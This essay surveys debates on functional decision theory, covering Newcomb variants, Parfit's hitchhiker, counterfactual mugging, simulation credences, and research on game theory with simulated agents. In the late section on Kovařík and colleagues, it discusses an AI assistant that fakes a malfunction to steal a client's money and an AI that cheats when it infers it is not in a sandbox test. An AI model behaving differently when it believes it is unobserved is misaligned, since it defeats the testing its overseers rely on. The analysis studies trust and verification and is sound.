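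A decision procedure is much smaller than a whole person. A predictor might easily work out whether Nora would take one box without knowing what she would draw on a whiteboard. Such a predictor instantiates her decision procedure but not Nora. Soares thinks that his decision procedure controls what happens after each of its instances, and that some of those instances may have run before he made his choice. He therefore doesn't claim that he can control the past. Similarly, someone might check whether 7 divides 1331 and bet on the result. If Soares later does the same division while testing whether 1331 is prime, it would be odd to say that his longer calculation caused the bet.

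Carlsmith replied that the idea would still feel magical to him. If his algorithm were running in a squid-person ten light-years away, he would feel that he was controlling something else, because he identifies with his whole self. Soares answered with a stag hunt. In this game, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing, so hunting hares is safer. Soares said that he and Carlsmith would do the same calculation and reach the same choice. Neither would control the other, because the calculation would govern both. But if each had to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, with a bonus for identical pictures, their pictures wouldn't match, because what they drew would depend on everything that makes them different people. Carlsmith found this way of talking coherent, but suspected that the disagreement was partly about words.

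A predictor can rely on a small algorithm only for people who have already settled on a fairly standard way of deciding. Soares concedes that when someone is still wavering between decision theories, her choice depends on much more about her, such as details of her personality and the arguments she has just heard. A predictor that ran only a simple procedure would then often be wrong about her, and it might need something closer to Aaronson's full simulation.

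Vladimir Nesov, another participant in these debates, has asked which algorithm an agent is and what runs it. Yudkowsky and Soares give a broad answer to the second question, allowing the predictor's representation of the agent to be a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. The first question is harder, and the answer can determine what Nora should do.

When Yudkowsky and Soares analyse the smoking case, they treat an agent who likes smoking and one who doesn't as running different decision functions, and changing the output of one doesn't change the output of the other. By that standard, the predictor's copy of Nora, edited to support a museum instead of her charity, doesn't run her function. She should then take both boxes, and she loses the million as the causal theorist did. To get the million, she has to describe her algorithm more abstractly, perhaps as "do what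 is best for my cause, whatever it is", because the copy runs that too. But FDT doesn't specify how abstract the description should be. A very abstract one would include almost every competent decision-maker, and a very detailed one would exclude a copy that differed from her only in liking coffee less.

### When two systems run the same algorithm

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that physical facts determine which algorithm a system runs. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign wherever we would expect none and omits it wherever we would expect one. The foreign calculator might work out each sum and then give the negative of the answer, or people there might use the minus sign for positive numbers, in which case it runs the same algorithm as ours in a different notation. MacAskill thinks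 there are only two physical processes, and that which algorithms they run depends on how we interpret their symbols. If so, under FDT, Nora should take one box on one interpretation of the predictor's computer and both on another, and nothing makes either interpretation correct.

One reader replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that we can match up their states one by one, and that this is all FDT needs. A simulation that outputs "deux boîtes" has made the same choice as an agent who says "two boxes". This seems right for Newcomb's problem, because the predictor acts on the output. If a final state of the computer leads the predictor to put the million in the box, then that state represents one-boxing in this problem, and we aren't free to interpret it otherwise.

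However, this reply doesn't deal with the rest of the world. On most accounts, a physical process runs an algorithm if we can map its states onto the algorithm's steps. So many mappings are possible that many processes may run many algorithms at once. MacAskill suggests that some part of the US economy might happen to match the decision function. If so, when Nora imagined a different output, she would also have to imagine a different economy, which could matter far more than what is in the boxes.

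Abram Demski, who defends this family of theories, agrees that a successful account must avoid this result, which he considers one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. But he thinks we still need facts about which computations are running, because whether an organism is suffering seems to depend on them. Neal's functionalism about consciousness has a similar problem, so the problem isn't a reason to prefer his argument to FDT.

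MacAskill also considers predictors that run nothing like Nora's algorithm. One might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. On the most natural reading of FDT, this is a mere correlation, so Nora should take both boxes. MacAskill counts this against the theory, because the intuition for one-boxing didn't seem to depend on how the predictor works. Several of his readers thought FDT's verdict was correct. Demski suggested that there might be some dependence even here. Suppose Nora is Scottish and takes both boxes because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If she imagines choosing differently, perhaps she should imagine that the others who read it do too, although that might not be enough to change the forecast.

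If FDT does recommend taking both boxes here, its advice matches Neal's for both the predictor that uses categories and the one that runs a simulation. The disagreement is then limited to cases where the causal theorist knows she isn't the simulation, or doesn't care what happens to the other run.

MacAskill also objects to drawing a line between correlation and prediction. Suppose a physical process, like a lesion, affects both what Nora chooses and whether there is money in the box. If we gradually make the process more complicated until it is a predictor, then at some point a tiny physical change must switch the right choice from taking two boxes to taking one. His critics replied that any theory that recommends the best option has such switches, since a tiny rise in one hotel's price can make another hotel the better choice.

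That reply isn't quite enough, because the two hotels are almost equally good when the traveller switches. If a process either runs Nora's algorithm or doesn't, her gain from one-boxing could jump from −$1,000 to nearly $1,000,000. The jump can be avoided only if dependence comes in degrees. If changing her output would raise the probability of a full box by d, one-boxing gains d × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which passes smoothly through zero at d = 0.001. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that errors weaken the dependence, but they don't explain how to measure it when a process only partly resembles the algorithm.

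### Supposing that the output were different

Even if Nora knew exactly what runs her algorithm, she would still have to work out what would happen if its output were different. Suppose that its output is "one box". Logic determines that output, just as it determines the sum of 6288 and 1048, so when she supposes that the output is "both boxes", she is supposing something impossible. Philosophers call this a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about counterpossibles, and that this is the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They assume that the agent already has a correct diagram of what depends on what.

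Schwarz thinks this leaves out too much. Mathematicians often suppose something impossible, such as a largest prime number, but they do so to derive a contradiction, from which anything follows. If Nora reasoned this way, she could conclude that if her function gave "both boxes", the opaque box would be empty, and also that it would contain a million dollars. Her probabilities would also break the usual rules, because she would remain certain of the axioms of arithmetic while denying something they imply. Schwarz also asks whether she can assume that FDT would still give its usual answers to other problems. If she can't, she might have to choose an act here because of the benefits of choosing a different act in another problem.

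He suggests that Nora could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes. Such agents exist, so this isn't impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea, in which she imagines having a different decision function. They reject it because the predictor has studied the function she actually has, so she would still need to imagine that function behaving differently.

This conclusion seems premature. If Nora had been a different kind of agent when she entered the examination room, the predictor would have measured that agent and based its forecast on what it found. Schwarz's suggestion should therefore work for a simulated copy, or for anything else made by examining her. It wouldn't work for an alien who adopted the same decision theory independently, because the alien would have adopted it whatever kind of agent Nora was. So the impossible supposition may be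 necessary only for people who want her decision to cover the alien as well.

MacAskill raised a similar worry, and Demski replied that CDT has the same gap. Yudkowsky had already pointed out that a causal theorist also has to get her starting diagram from somewhere. Demski added that if physics is mathematics, suppositions about causes are suppositions about mathematics too. He withdrew that argument after another reader replied that we can define what a physical system would do if its state suddenly changed. He also described simplified agents for which this kind of reasoning is well defined, because what counts as possible for them depends on what they can prove about themselves. CDT still seems to be in the better position, since Yudkowsky and Soares grant that we have good methods for discovering causes from observation and experiment, but none yet for discovering other kinds of subjunctive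 dependence.

### Whether agents who follow FDT do better

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that agents who follow it get more of what they want. MacAskill and Schwarz both reply that this depends on which agents we compare. Among people who can see a million dollars in a transparent box, those who take both boxes do better. FDT agents do better only if we also count how rarely two-boxers see the million.

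Someone could also punish people for following FDT, so Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. They admit that this is hard to make precise. If someone punishes everyone who acts the same way as a copy of an FDT agent, that agent always loses, even though the punishment doesn't depend on her reasons.

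The same dispute resurfaced in June 2026, when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog published *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. One of his examples is a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. One reader replied that such a case can be invented against any theory. A July post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, calls the debate an impasse and tries to resolve it by suggesting that FDT's defenders have a different aim from academic decision theorists.

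MacAskill had similarly suggested using CDT to assess characters and dispositions as well as acts. Defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma would then be the right act, but the right sort of person to be would be one who cooperates. This works well when other people respond to one's character, but it seems less satisfying for Carlsmith's programs. On this view, a program should have become the sort that sends the money before it was copied, but once copied it should keep the money. Carlsmith thinks the argument for sending the money is just as good after the copying.

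Schwarz gives an example where sharing an algorithm with someone else causes a problem for FDT. A man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows it would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having a child, the man would probably never have existed, so under FDT he should have one. A causal theorist with the same father can stay childless and have a better life.

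One reader objected that the case is impossible because no line of ancestors could ever have started reasoning like this. Schwarz replied that he didn't mean the two choices to match with certainty, and the case is possible if they are only likely to match. The man then chooses as if his own birth were still undecided, because an earlier instance of his algorithm decided it. He might accept this if he identifies with the algorithm, but if he identifies with his own trajectory, which began after his father's decision, it is hard to see why he should make himself miserable.

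In an example from MacAskill, Nora must choose between two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor simulated her to decide whether to put the bomb in Left, which it would do only if it forecast that she would take Right. It left a note saying that it forecast Right, and it errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Nora is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor. Under FDT, she should take Left, because if her algorithm output Left, the predictor would almost certainly have left the bomb out. MacAskill thinks this can't be right, because someone who knows exactly what each option will lead to should choose the better result.

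Demski replies that we should judge her policy by the odds before the predictor made its forecast, as we would judge a gambler's bet by its odds and not by how the dice fell. An agent who would take Left saves $100 in all but one in a trillion trillion cases.

Another reader asked what the simulation sees. If it sees no bomb, the predictor can't learn from its choice what Nora would do on seeing one, and she should take Right whichever theory she follows. If it sees a bomb, she may be the simulation, and causal reasoning no longer clearly favours Right. Suppose she cares about the original and expects both runs to take Left. The original then sees a bomb only if the predictor makes a mistake, so anyone looking at a bomb is almost certainly the simulation. By taking Right, she would cause the predictor to put a real bomb in Left, which she expects the original to take. But if she expects both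 runs to take Right, she is about as likely to be the original as the simulation, and taking Left would mean a roughly even chance of burning to death for the sake of $100. Either expectation gives her a reason to act as she expects to, so a causal theorist could end up with either.

MacAskill could add that Nora somehow knows she is the original. Under CDT she should then take Right. Under FDT she should still take Left and burn to death, for the sake of the far more common case in which the only Nora who sees a bomb is the simulated one.

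## When the simulated situation never becomes real

In MacAskill's example, the predictor decides whether to put a bomb in Left by working out what Nora would do if she saw one there. If she would still take Left, she will almost certainly never see one. If the predictor is also perfect, seeing one may be impossible for her, and it is then unclear whose choice the predictor is forecasting.

### A full box that some people never see

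Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, so Nora sees whether the million is there before she chooses. As Gary Drescher describes this version in his book *Good and Real*, the predictor simulates the agent on the assumption that the million is in the box, then puts the million there for real if and only if the simulated agent takes one box. With a perfect predictor, Nora's winnings depend on her dispositions as follows.

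| If she saw a full box | If she saw an empty box | What the original sees | What she takes home |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | Full | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Both | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Both | One box | Empty | $0 |
| Both | Both | Empty | $1,000 |

One reader thought that people who would take both boxes only if they saw the million made the problem incoherent, because the contents of the box could never match their choice. Drescher replied that they don't have to match, because the predictor forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing a full box. These people would take both boxes in that case, so they find the box empty.

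Anyone who would take both boxes if she saw the million in one of them never sees it, and she loses it because of what she would do if she did. Who, then, is the agent that sees a full box and takes both?

### The copy in front of the full box

If the predictor's simulation has experiences, the obvious answer is that the copy sees the million when the real box is empty. So when Nora sees the million, she should wonder whether she is the copy. If she expects to take only one box, the copy and the original both see the million, and she is equally likely to be either. If she expects to take both, the original will find an empty box, so Nora must be the copy.

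If Nora is a causal theorist who wants the original to have the money, she should take one box whether she expects to take one or both. Suppose she would take both if she saw that the million-dollar box was empty. If she expects to take only one when it is full, one-boxing gains 0.5 × $999,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,000. If she expects to take both when it is full, she knows that she is the copy, and taking one causes the original to leave with $1,001,000 instead of $1,000. This makes the decision more stable than the one about the bomb, where expecting to make either choice justified making it. An evidential theorist also takes one box, because taking both would prove that she is the copy and that the original gets only $1,000. So the wide agreement that both theories favour taking both boxes here depends on Nora being sure that she is the original.

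The predictor might run more than one simulation. Suppose it wants the contents of the box to match Nora's choice, so it tests her with a full box and with an empty one, and has a default for people who match both set-ups or neither. That makes two simulated runs and one real run, so her credence in being simulated should be 2/3 under both halfing and thirding. A predictor with less time could pick one set-up at random and test the other only if her choice didn't match the first. If Nora always takes one box, it runs one simulation if it starts with the full box and two if it starts with the empty one. Her credence should then be 3/5 if she thirds and 7/12 if she halves.

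However, these credences apply only before Nora looks in the boxes. Once she sees a million, she can rule out being the simulation with the empty box. If she always takes one box, one simulated run and one real run remain under either scheme, so her credence that she is simulated falls to 1/2. That is still far above the 0.1% threshold for favouring one-boxing.

The harder problem is that there may be no copy of Nora. Leong objects in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* that a predictor might work out what she will do by high-level reasoning, without running a complete simulation of her. Then nobody, real or simulated, sees a full box and takes both, so we need another account of what the predictor is forecasting.

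### An input instead of a situation

Leong distinguishes two ways of imagining that somebody had acted differently. Causal theorists use what he calls a decision counterfactual, in which the person has the same past but acts out of character at the last moment, as when someone who has always defected suddenly cooperates. A raw counterfactual instead imagines a whole consistent history in which the person was a cooperator to begin with. Leong thinks decision counterfactuals are a convenient substitute for raw ones. The substitute stops working when something else in the problem, such as a predictor, depends on what the person was like earlier.

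In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, two consistent histories fit what Nora knows, and she does better in the one where she takes one box. If the boxes are transparent and the predictor is perfect, then once she sees the million, the only consistent history is the one where she takes one box, so she has no alternative to compare it with. Leong restores the choice by erasing the information that the box is full and comparing how well the person at the end of the problem does, whatever she saw. In one history she sees a million and takes one box, and in the other she sees an empty box and takes both, which leaves her $999,000 worse off.

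We also need to decide how much information about Nora to erase. In one of Leong's examples, people who take one box can then choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and people who take both can choose between nothing and $10 million. If we erase everything about how Nora makes decisions, including that she prefers more money to less, we can't tell which amount she would choose, so neither option has a definite payoff. Leong solves this by comparing policies that cover all of the choices at once. The best policy is to take both boxes and then the $10 million.

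Erasure alone doesn't explain why a two-boxer finds an empty box. The predictor has to forecast what she would do in front of a full box, but she can never be in front of one. We could give the predictor a tiny chance of error, which would make the situation unlikely instead of impossible, but Leong points out that an agent may want to act differently when the predictor really is perfect. He proposes that the predictor instead gives the agent an input that represents the situation. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the question of what happens in an impossible situation has no useful answer. But any program does something when it receives an input, even if it only crashes, and it can respond differently to different inputs. "Nora would take both boxes" then means that her decision procedure outputs "take both boxes" when its input describes a full box.

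One reader of Leong's work objected to his calling the impossible situation meaningless. An agent reasoning about such a situation from the inside might be unable to tell that it was impossible. If she always assumed that it was possible, she would reason badly in the impossible cases, and a predictor might reward or punish her for how she reasons there. This objection seems right, and it gives Nora a practical reason not to treat seeing a million dollars as proof of where she is, even if nobody ever simulates her.

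The weakness in Leong's approach is that the answer depends on what we erase. If we keep the fact that Nora sees the million and erase the assumption that the predictor is perfect, both choices are consistent with what she knows, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Leong later became unhappy with the term "erasure" and preferred to say that we relax the assumption that Nora herself sees the full box. He thinks we treat the relaxed problem as the same one by social convention, not because of mathematics. We may learn from the convention which question decision theorists usually mean to ask, but someone with a million dollars in front of her could still want an answer to the unrelaxed problem.

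### An option that contradicts what the agent sees

Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure. A driver who is a perfect predictor finds Nora dying in the desert. He will take her to the city only if he predicts that she will withdraw $10,000 there and give it to him, and he can't force her to pay. Nora is now at the cash machine. If she is a causal theorist and is certain that she is the original and not a simulation, she should walk away without paying, because her decision can't put her back in the desert.

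Soares thinks Nora should pay. Critics say that paying gives up a guaranteed $10,000. He replies that the money isn't guaranteed, because if the driver predicts perfectly, Nora can't end up safe in the city without paying. Soares compares the problem to being offered a cookie or a bonk on the head and being told that you will choose the bonk. You could refute the announcement by taking the cookie, but you don't know whether you should until you know what happens to people who refute it. In the hitchhiker's case, they die in the desert. So when Nora imagines keeping the money, she should imagine dying there, even though she remembers the drive to the city. Similarly, a person who imagines taking both transparent boxes should imagine finding one of them empty.

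Soares accepts that a critic can call this a false account of what would happen if she didn't pay. He only denies that it involves turning down money she could have had. That is a fair reply to the complaint about guaranteed payoffs, but the dispute is then over whether she should imagine her location changing with her choice, and causal theorists have always denied that she should.

Soares also argues that the driver doesn't need to be perfect, based on a proof he says he has only jotted down. We can divide any such problem into the case where the predictor reasoned accurately and the case where it didn't. Everyone agrees that Nora should keep the money if the driver was mistaken, and he thinks the main decision theories agree on how to combine the cases. Any disagreement must then be about the accurate case, where keeping the money is contradictory.

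A causal theorist doesn't have to divide the problem by whether the driver was right. Causal theorists divide problems into cases that the agent's choice can't affect, such as what the driver predicted. Once Nora is in the city, the driver has already predicted that she will pay, and her choice determines whether he was right. So the argument seems to assume the kind of dependence it is meant to support.

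Soares's answer is also awkward if the driver predicts by running a simulation. If the simulated copy walks away from the cash machine without paying, there is no contradiction. The driver sees what it did and leaves the original in the desert, so the original's death is an ordinary causal consequence of the copy keeping the money. Only the original would face a contradiction by walking away, and Nora doesn't know whether she is the original. If she cares about the original's life, she should still pay, but for the causal theorist's reason rather than Soares's.

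### Paying for the side of the coin that didn't come up

The hitchhiker who pays is alive, and the one-boxer has a million dollars. Both give something up but end up better off than they would have with a different disposition. The LessWrong wiki's entry on counterfactual mugging contrasts these cases with "mixed-upside" ones, in which the benefit goes to another possible self.

Vladimir Nesov introduced the best-known example in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A predictor tells Nora that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay on tails. Nora knows that the predictor is honest and that she will never meet it again. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But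 Nora first hears about the game after the toss, when she can only lose by paying. Nesov adds that the coin may be deterministic, so that there is no real world, or almost none, in which it landed heads.

Nora should refuse under both CDT and EDT, but she should pay under updateless decision theory. This theory is a close relative of FDT in which the agent follows the policy that looked best before she made any observations.

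One reader offered a more familiar version of Nesov's case. A company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two are left, one of which must win. You aren't home, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Most people would probably pay him. But another reader pointed out that you have a long relationship with Bob and none with Nesov's predictor. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept the prize if he had thought you wouldn't pay him back. Without that condition, the example leaves out what makes Nesov's case difficult.

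Another reader imagined a second being, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Nesov's predictor. Let p be the probability of meeting this being instead of the predictor. A policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. Some participants replied that Nora has met the predictor, so the other being is irrelevant. But an updateless agent is supposed to ignore her observation of the coin, so she would need to explain why she may still consider whom she has met. A better reply is that beings who reward refusal are probably not that common.

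The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, which Leong and another participant proposed independently, is a more direct argument for caring about the other side of the coin. The predictor asks Nora for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays her $10,000 if she would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who pays on both sides always gains $9,900. Someone who considers only the side that came up keeps her $100 and receives nothing. This is a good reason not to ignore the other side completely, but the person who pays here gains whichever way the coin lands, so one could accept it and still refuse Nesov's request.

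In *Good and Real*, Drescher had already described a similar case, a version of Newcomb's problem with two simulations. The agent finds the large box empty, and Drescher argues that it should still leave the $1,000 behind. He considers Nesov's version clearer because it has only one simulation and the predictor tells the agent how the coin landed, whereas the agent in his own version has to deduce the outcome. Drescher and Nesov judge the choice by the probabilities from before the random event. Both note that this is easier to justify if the event is quantum and each outcome occurs in a different branch of the universe.

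### If the other side contains a simulation

Nesov says that the predictor can compute what Nora would have done, but doesn't say how. Suppose that if the coin lands heads, the predictor runs a simulation in which Nora hears that it landed tails and decides whether to pay. Then someone hears the request however the coin lands, since the original hears it on tails and the copy hears it on heads.

When Nora hears the request, she might reasonably give equal credence to being the original and being the copy. Paying causes the original to receive $10,000 if she is the copy, and costs her $100 if she is the original. The expected gain is $4,950, the same as Nesov's figure from before the toss, but now a causal theorist can accept it. She should pay if her credence in being the copy is above 1 in 101. If the predictor only does a calculation that nobody experiences, a causal theorist should refuse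 to pay.

Nesov's assumption that the predictor is honest causes a problem for this argument. The copy hears that the coin landed tails when it landed heads. If the predictor is honest with copies too, Nora can infer that she is the original and that paying would only lose her $100. She has a reason to pay only if the predictor may mislead copies. The problem is worse in a version that uses the 10,000th digit of pi instead of a coin, with an odd digit counting as heads. To convince the copy that an odd digit was even, the predictor might have to stop it from doing the arithmetic correctly.

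The simulation must also affect the payoff, or the possibility that she is the simulation gives Nora no reason to pay. Suppose a bystander simulates her out of curiosity and does nothing with the result. Paying then achieves nothing if she is the simulation and loses her $100 if she is the original.

Counting simulations can even lead Nora to accept a bad deal. Suppose the predictor asks for $101 on tails and gives $100 on heads only if two copies of her would both pay. Before the toss, a policy of paying loses 50 cents on average. But if Nora thirds, her credence in being one of the copies is 2/3. If she expects the other runs to pay, she reasons that the original Nora would lose $100 if either copy refused. Paying then appears to gain 2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33. If she expects the other runs to refuse, she should refuse too. A causal theorist can therefore get stuck with the worse policy,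 as with Neal's predictor that follows the majority of three simulations.

### Keeping faith with an earlier self

Someone who is certain that nobody has simulated her might still pay because of a commitment. In the problem with transparent boxes, Nora could put $1,001 in escrow before she sees the boxes, to be returned only if she takes one box. If she then saw the million, taking both boxes would leave her $1 worse off than taking one. She therefore takes one, and the predictor fills it because it foresaw her choice.

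An evidential theorist has a reason to set up the escrow if she expects to take both boxes without it, because the escrow then raises her expected winnings from $1,000 to $1,000,000. If she only compares one-boxing with the escrow to one-boxing without it, she will see no benefit and won't pay even a small fee. A causal theorist also has a reason to set it up if the predictor hasn't examined her yet.

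Nesov rules out arrangements like this, because Nora doesn't know about the game in time. A more general commitment might still cover it. One suggestion is to resolve always to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to in advance. Someone who did this before she went into the desert would pay the driver out of loyalty to her earlier self, without having to believe that she was changing the past or that keeping the money was impossible. People already do something similar when they get up early because they decided to the evening before. In practice, the resolution leads to almost the same actions as FDT, including burning to death for the sake of $100 in MacAskill's bomb case.

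This reason for paying depends on the connection between Nora's intention and her act of carrying it out, which Parfit counted among the connections that join the stages of a life. It doesn't require a simulation, and it applies even if Nora is certain that she is the original. The possibility of being a copy can give a reason even to an agent who has never resolved anything, but that reason disappears once she learns that she is the original. The two reasons can also conflict. Nobody would commit in advance to the $101 deal, because it loses money on average, but someone who thinks she may be one of the copies could persuade herself to accept it.

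Drescher doubts that a cultivated disposition gives an agent a reason to act. Unless the disposition removes her later choice, she still needs a reason to follow it when the time comes, and he sees no good explanation of why that reason should depend on whether she cultivated it earlier.

A defender could reply that many people care about keeping faith with their earlier selves. That may explain why they pay, but it adds something to their preferences, and a person who cared only about money would have no reason to do the same. The reply is weaker still if Nora never made a resolution and only would have made one if she had thought of it. She then has no promise to keep. She is following the ex ante optimal policy rather than being loyal to an earlier self, and the causal theorist will ask why she should follow it.

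### A copy that thinks it has found out

In *The simulation epiphany problem* (2019), Koen Holtman imagines a copy who becomes convinced that he is simulated. A robot butler called PAL chooses what to do by simulating the results of its options, and its simulations include its owner, Dave. Dave asks for coffee, and PAL can take its usual short route to the coffee machine or a longer one. When PAL simulates taking the long route, the simulated Dave is puzzled. He knows that PAL computers never make mistakes, so he concludes that he is inside one of PAL's simulations. Pleased to have learned what his creator wants, he picks PAL up and runs with it to the coffee machine. PAL therefore calculates that the long route is faster and takes it in the real house.

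One reader replied that the simulated Dave's conclusion was unfounded, because the real Dave would soon see exactly the same thing. But the real Dave sees it only because the simulated one jumped to that conclusion. If the simulated Dave had just stood there, PAL would have taken the short route, and only a simulated Dave would have seen it on the long one. So a Dave who would carry PAL should think he is about as likely to be real as simulated, while a Dave who wouldn't can be sure that he is simulated. Likewise, when Nora sees a full box, she can conclude that she must be the copy only if she would take both boxes.

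Holtman, referring to Leong's work, considers erasing some of the simulated Dave's knowledge so that he no longer expects PAL to take the short route. In Leong's analysis, an outside observer does the forgetting, so nothing happens to the agent. In Holtman's case, PAL would have to simulate a Dave with gaps in his memory, which Holtman notes would make it harder for PAL to avoid bumping into the real Dave. Holtman also imagines a simulated Dave who notices that there are only five colours and that everything consists of polygons. This Dave would have good evidence that he is simulated, but a reader pointed out that such a crude simulation would predict the real Dave badly and probably wouldn't be detailed enough for the simulated Dave to notice these things.

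A wrong prediction about what Dave would do can also go uncorrected. If PAL wrongly expects Dave to carry it, it takes the long route, sees that he doesn't, and can adjust its model. But if it wrongly expects him to attack it when he decides that he is simulated, it avoids the long route and never finds out that it was wrong, unless it sometimes takes that route just to see what happens. An imperfect predictor can make the same kind of mistake with transparent boxes. Suppose it leaves the box empty for someone who would have taken only one box if she had seen the million. Drescher points out that the forecast is wrong even if she takes both boxes after seeing the empty one. To anyone watching, though, the prediction will look correct.

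## Cooperation between agents who simulate each other

Nora's predictor isn't trying to make money from her, and she has no simulation of it. The situation is more complicated when the simulator also has something to gain or lose, and more complicated still when both parties can model each other.

### Paying to see what the other player will do

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) begins with a game about trust. Alice has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If she trusts Bobble and it cooperates, they make a profit of $50,000 and split it. But Bobble could instruct the AI to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. Alice expects this, so she declines the offer and neither of them gains anything.

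Bobble then shares some of the AI's code. Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and see what it will do. After simulating, she trusts Bobble only if the simulated AI cooperates. If Bobble always cooperated, she would save the fee and trust it blindly, but Bobble would cheat if she always did that. They are in equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing strategy alone, when Bobble cheats 7% of the time and Alice simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts blindly.

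| Option | Calculation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Alice simulates | 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000 | $16,250 |
| Alice trusts blindly | 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 | $16,250 |
| Bobble cooperates | Alice trusts it either way | $25,000 |
| Bobble cheats | 1/6 × $150,000 | $25,000 |

Both do better than if Alice walked away, although her walking away is also an equilibrium. When the fee is lower, Bobble cheats less often; its probability of cheating is 1% for every $1,000 of the fee. Alice doesn't simulate more often, because she has to simulate five times out of six to keep Bobble indifferent between its options, and the fee doesn't affect Bobble's payoffs. If the fee is above $20,000, Alice would lose money on average, and the cooperative equilibrium disappears.

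The general results are more mixed. Most games become easier to solve when simulating the other player reduces the simulator's payoff only slightly. If the payoffs contain no coincidental ties, each player in equilibrium either sticks to one option or mixes just two, so a computer can find every equilibrium in time proportional to the size of the payoff table. In some games, lack of trust is the only obstacle, meaning that both players would gain if the simulated player could openly commit to an action first. Again barring certain ties, the option to simulate always gives these games an equilibrium that is better for both players than any they had before, provided that simulating reduces the payoff by a small enough amount.

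But simulation can also leave both players worse off. Suppose a woman and a man can start a business worth 100 to each of them. She will protect the profits with a four-letter password. He could guess it and steal the money, but he has one chance in 456,976 and goes to prison if he is wrong, so he doesn't try. If he can cheaply simulate her choosing the password, he will steal the money. She foresees this and refuses to start the business, so both get nothing. Kovařík and colleagues also prove that for games in general there is probably no quick way to tell whether simulation will help.

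### Does the simulated player know?

In this model, the AI either doesn't find out that Alice is simulating it or can't react if it does. The AI also doesn't need to care what happens to Bobble, because Bobble has already decided what to do. Bobble knows that Alice usually simulates the AI, but never considers whether it is in the sandbox.

The result changes if the AI decides separately each time it runs. Suppose it reasons causally, wants Bobble to have as much money as possible, and can't tell whether it is in the sandbox. Alice still simulates it five times out of six. If the AI expects its other run to cooperate, thirding gives it a credence of 5/11 in being the simulation, since there are five simulated runs for every six real ones. Cooperating gains Bobble $25,000 if the run is simulated, because Alice then trusts the AI, but costs Bobble $125,000 if the run is real. Cooperating therefore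 loses Bobble about $57,000 on average, so the AI cheats. If it expects the other run to cheat, it cooperates, because if it is the simulation, this may persuade Alice to hand her money to the real run, which will steal it.

If the two runs randomise separately, the AI's only consistent policy is to cooperate half the time, and Alice then learns nothing about one run by watching the other. So the possibility of being the simulation isn't enough to make this AI trustworthy, although it was enough to make Nora take one box. Nora stood to lose only $1,000 if she was the original. If the AI treated its choice as determining what happens in both runs, it would be as predictable as Bobble's instructions. The model doesn't depend on this, because Bobble fixes the AI's behaviour in advance.

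The model also assumes that the simulation reveals the result of any random choice the AI will make. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption, so the simulator learns only the probabilities. Bobble could then have the AI cooperate just over 80% of the time, which would make trusting it barely better for Alice than walking away. With so little to gain, she wouldn't pay to simulate it. Simulation of this kind can still help in some other games, for example if the simulator can choose how far to trust the other player.

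### Watching a simulation of your own game

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer 2024), both players watch the same simulation of themselves playing the game before they choose. Suppose two programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma this way. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

A single simulation doesn't lead to cooperation, because it is like playing two rounds when only the second counts. The real programs see a screen, so they can infer that they are real and that nobody will respond to what they do, and they defect. The simulated programs have no screen, so they can infer that they are simulated, but also that the real programs will defect regardless of what happens in the simulation.

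Now suppose the simulated programs also have a device that shows them a further simulation, and so on. Each device has a 1% chance of not running, so the chain eventually ends. The programs at the bottom see no simulation and choose immediately. The pair above watches them and then chooses, and this continues up to the real pair. Only the real pair's choices determine the payoffs.

A program that sees 40 nested simulations on its screen may be real, or another pair may be watching it. The chance of at least 40 levels is 0.99⁴⁰, and the chance of exactly 40 is 0.99⁴⁰ × 0.01, so the program should be 1% confident that it is real. The same calculation gives 1% for any number of simulations.

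This gives the program a reason to cooperate. Suppose both programs follow grim trigger, which means they cooperate unless they have seen a defection in a simulation. If the program defects and is real, it gets 5 instead of 3. If it is simulated, every pair above sees the defection and defects too, so its real counterpart gets 2 instead of 3. Defecting therefore changes the expected payoff by 0.01 × 2 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.97. With these payoffs, cooperation is stable as long as the device refuses less than a third of the time.

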